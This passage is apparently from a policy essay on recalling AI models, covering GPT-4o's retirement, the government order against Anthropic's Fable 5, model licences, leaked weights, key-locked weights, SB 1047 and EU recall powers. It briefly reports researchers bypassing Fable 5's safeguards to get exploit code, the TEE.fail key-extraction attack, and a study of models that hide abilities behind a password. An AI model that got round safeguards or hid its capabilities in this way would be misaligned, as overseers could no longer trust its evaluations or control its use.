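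Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from those nine days in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52 per cent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This result is suggestive at best, because the group of 31 is tiny and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

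OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o allows a rough test of whether notice helps. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users the same 15 days' notice that UCITA would have required before a software supplier shut off a customer. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

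Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the second removal, despite the notice, rather than the first. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 11,613 asked for continued access and only 311 for compensation or similar redress. Kindle owners and players of The Crew had also mostly wanted the product itself back. But the posts came from 6,270 accounts, a very small part of ChatGPT's audience, and this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

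Another 976 posts asked for long-term preservation, local use or open weights. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could never have recalled GPT-4o, which is presumably one reason it did not publish them. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API, but Wu notes that four days after the retirement OpenAI also withdrew the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT.

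A subscriber has a weaker claim than the buyer of an e-book because the subscriber paid for a month's service, not for a particular model. In Europe, Article 19 of the digital content directive would still apply to a change that did more than minor harm. Under that article, the August removal looks harder to defend than the February one because it came without warning. The remedy is the right to leave the contract free of charge, but ChatGPT subscribers can already cancel each month.

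### Two models withdrawn by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US export-control order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It disabled the models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

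The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow weakness.

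Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. An order of this kind could not affect copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded. This strengthens Anthropic's complaint that the order achieved little, though the government was acting on the model it could reach. Anthropic also stood to benefit from the comparison.

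The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. This partial release covered more than 100 companies and agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, users complained about the model's performance once it was back.

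Fable's customers had done nothing wrong, and their supplier had wanted to keep serving them. Buyers of F-35s worry about the same kind of dependence on Washington. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute that takes a hard line on China, argued that such abrupt changes had driven more American firms to Chinese models. The order may have added slightly to that trend, but it cannot have started it, because two House committees had begun investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April, two months earlier.

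### Licences that end and licences that don't

A user who holds readable weights can keep them even if the developer or the licence forbids it. The developer can still delete its own download page, ask other sites to remove copies, stop hosting the model, end the user's licence and sue. In late 2025, Google removed Gemma, one of its downloadable models, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation about her. People who had downloaded the weights could carry on using them.

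Licences for downloaded models differ in whether the permission can end:

| Licence | What can end it | What the user must then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Llama licence | Meta may end it if the user breaches any term, and it ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights | Delete the model and stop using it |
| Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma | Google may end them if the user breaches any term | Delete all copies, including modified ones |
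| Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence | Nothing ends the copyright permission, which is "irrevocable", but the patent permission ends if the user brings a patent suit over the work | Nothing |

In the Gemma terms, Google also reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". That right has no practical effect on a copy stored on an offline laptop. It would matter on Google's own services, and it might have let Google add remote controls to later software without breaking a promise.

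Llama's terms are easy to breach. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out need separate permission to use it, and Meta's use policy forbids military work. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it.

Enforcement has mostly gone through websites. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company used copyright notices to get a download script removed from GitHub, but the weights kept circulating. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has also removed some models itself. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a co-founder took down one of the Xi models partly because it breached the terms of the software it was built on, although similar models of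 Joe Biden stayed up.

Public embarrassment can influence a company that wants to keep its reputation. In March 2026 a user discovered that the coding tool Cursor had built its new model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Kimi licence requires large commercial products to display the name Kimi K2.5, but Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch. Cursor soon acknowledged the omission, and Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised partner.

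There seems to be no public case of a court ordering someone to delete downloaded weights because a developer had ended the licence. Nobody has settled whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process chooses the numbers. A developer that sought such an order might therefore have to rely on the contract alone, which would not bind someone who got the file from a friend. Lexmark had the same problem with firms that refilled its cartridges.

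### Models that came down and stayed around

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and reuploaded it elsewhere, and 404 Media concluded that it could effectively never be removed from the internet.

The few hours before Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 were long enough to download it. The largest version had about 141 billion weights. At two bytes each, the file is about 282 gigabytes, which takes around 38 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. OctoAI, which rented out access to models, was already running WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it, and published its own toxicity tests. Microsoft had also released the model under the Apache 2.0 license, so people who downloaded it in those hours had a permission that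 Microsoft could not take back, unless the researchers lacked authority to publish it.

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator, in August 2025 and removed the code in September, saying that people had used it in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Users had already copied the code, and they kept developing their own versions. More recently, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, published by the small site 0dev, reported that users were sharing copies of a Microsoft image generator after its official pages disappeared. The article gave no reason for the removal.

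Some takedowns are not about safety. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that many other tools relied on. Programs that fetched the file from that address stopped working until someone pointed them to a copy. A takedown therefore does some harm to honest users, who have to find a copy they can trust, while someone who wants the model for a bad purpose will usually make the effort to look for one.

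### Weights that need a key

A developer can let customers run a model on their own machines and still revoke it, but only by never giving them weights they can read. The usual design combines encryption with protected hardware, meaning a processor that keeps part of its memory sealed off even from the machine's owner:

1. The developer sends the customer an encrypted file.
2. The customer's processor opens a sealed area and produces a signed report of what software is running there.
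3. The developer's key server checks the report and the customer's licence, then sends a key that only the sealed area can read.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and runs the model.
5. To revoke access, the developer refuses the next key.

Revocation takes effect only when the machine next needs a key. If it needs one only at restart, a customer can keep the model running by leaving the machine on, so the developer would also want keys that expire, like the laser cutter's permits. Unlike offline licensing, which would stop a chip from running anything, this design stops only one model.

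This design is already sold commercially. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on machines in customers' buildings, using Nvidia processors with security features that protect the weights. It had previously kept the models on its own servers. The buyers are mainly governments and regulated companies that cannot send their data to an outside service. Often they could not have used Gemini any other way, which probably explains why the lock has caused so little complaint.

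Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that the protected mode slowed text generation on Nvidia's H100 processors by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less as the workload grew. Ordinary gaming cards lack this mode, so most people who run models at home could not use a file that requires it.

A locked model compares well with a hosted one on privacy. The prompts stay in the customer's building, and the key server needs to receive only the machine's identity and the time of its request. Anthropic, by contrast, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The developer of a locked model gives up that kind of monitoring, so it could revoke the model after misuse only if it learned of the misuse some other way.

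The main weakness is that the person holding the machine may be the attacker. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to read data travelling to a server's memory. They extracted the secret keys that protected processors from Intel and AMD use to sign their reports, and could use forged reports to defeat Nvidia's protection as well. The chipmakers say they don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. A bank is unlikely to try this, but a single thief could publish the weights, and the developer could then no longer revoke anyone's access to the model.

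Putting the lock inside the weights works even less well. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. Anyone who can read the weights can retrain them, so the next owner can remove an expiry date that was trained into a model.

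### Models that arrive with the operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft now install small models on phones and computers as part of the system software. The models run on the user's device, but the company replaces them and can remove them, much like any other system component.

Apple has already remotely disabled part of a feature that uses a model on the phone. In late 2024 the feature, which summarizes notifications, showed users a false headline about a murder suspect under the BBC's name. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple released an update that switched off the summaries for news apps. Apple brought them back later that year as an option with a warning. Few owners seem to have objected to losing the feature, which was free and had been getting the news wrong.

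Google's free Chrome browser downloads a model called Gemini Nano, updates it without asking, and deletes it if the computer runs short of disk space. Some users objected to receiving the model rather than losing it, complaining that it had taken up about 4 gigabytes without their agreement and came back after they deleted it.

Updates also create work for app developers. A developer can train a small add-on, called an adapter, to specialise Apple's model, but each adapter fits only one version, so the developer must train a new one whenever Apple changes the model. Someone who builds on downloaded weights never has to do this, but also gets no fixes.

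Companies can take these downloaded models back from ordinary users only because few people look for the file and copy it. In 2024 people copied Gemini Nano's weights out of a test version of Chrome and posted them on Hugging Face. A Chrome update can delete the file that Chrome installed, but it can't delete those copies.

### California's shutdown clause

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the early text defined as stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, that could include the computer of anyone who had downloaded the model. Critics concluded that nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a large model,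 since no developer could promise to shut down those copies.

Amendments narrowed the definition to training, and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Opponents of the bill kept attacking the kill switch over the summer. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in August that programmers would hesitate to build on code that someone might delete. Her objection applied more to the first version than to the amended one, which did not cover copies that programmers had downloaded.

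The narrowing made the duty possible to meet but removed most of it. Anthropic cut off two hosted models on the day it received the government's order, though no such law was in force. The clause would still have required developers to plan ahead, for example by considering whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how risky their use was. SB 53, the advanced AI law he signed a year later, contains no shutdown duty.

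### The European power to order a recall

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, although providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

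The Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, which a developer can do by closing its download page to Europeans. It defines recall as getting a system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. That definition covers AI systems, the finished products built on models, and it isn't clear how it applies to a file of model weights alone. A developer could tell its known customers to stop using the model, but it could not disable copies it has no connection to, and a fine for failing to disable them would be open to challenge because compliance was impossible.

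National authorities have a more useful power over the finished products, because they can require companies to take a risky system out of use, whoever made the model inside it. This would work on a bank or an employer, but the Act's duties on users do not cover someone running a model at home for personal reasons, so those copies would stay in use.

### Chinese models in American companies

The United States has no general rule on published weights. A January 2025 regulation would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights. The order against Fable 5 shows that the government can still act against a company that runs a model itself.

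On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American firms' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the trend with the spread of Huawei network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. It warned that models are far harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products.

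Press coverage made removing Chinese models sound harder than the report's foreword does. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported a warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, those figures describe earlier technologies such as Huawei's, while replacing the products built on a Chinese model "can take months of work". Months seems more realistic for one company, which can swap a file without sending engineers to cell towers, although it would have to retest everything that depended on the old model.

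According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore cannot switch off Airbnb's assistant, whereas Yutong might be able to stop a Norwegian bus. The worries here are what Alibaba trained into the models and that it cannot disable them remotely.

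The lack of a remote off switch also matters when a model has dangerous abilities. The report cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. It adds that anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Neither the United States nor China could recall the model, even if they decided that publishing it had been a mistake.

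The chairs' 12 recommendations therefore apply to the models' users rather than to downloaded copies. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. The list would not disable anything, but it would show a company told to remove a model where to look. The company would have to pay for the removal itself, as rural phone carriers feared they would with Huawei until Congress paid. According to the report, firms chose these models because they are cheap and work well, so many would probably resist unless an American replacement cost about the same.
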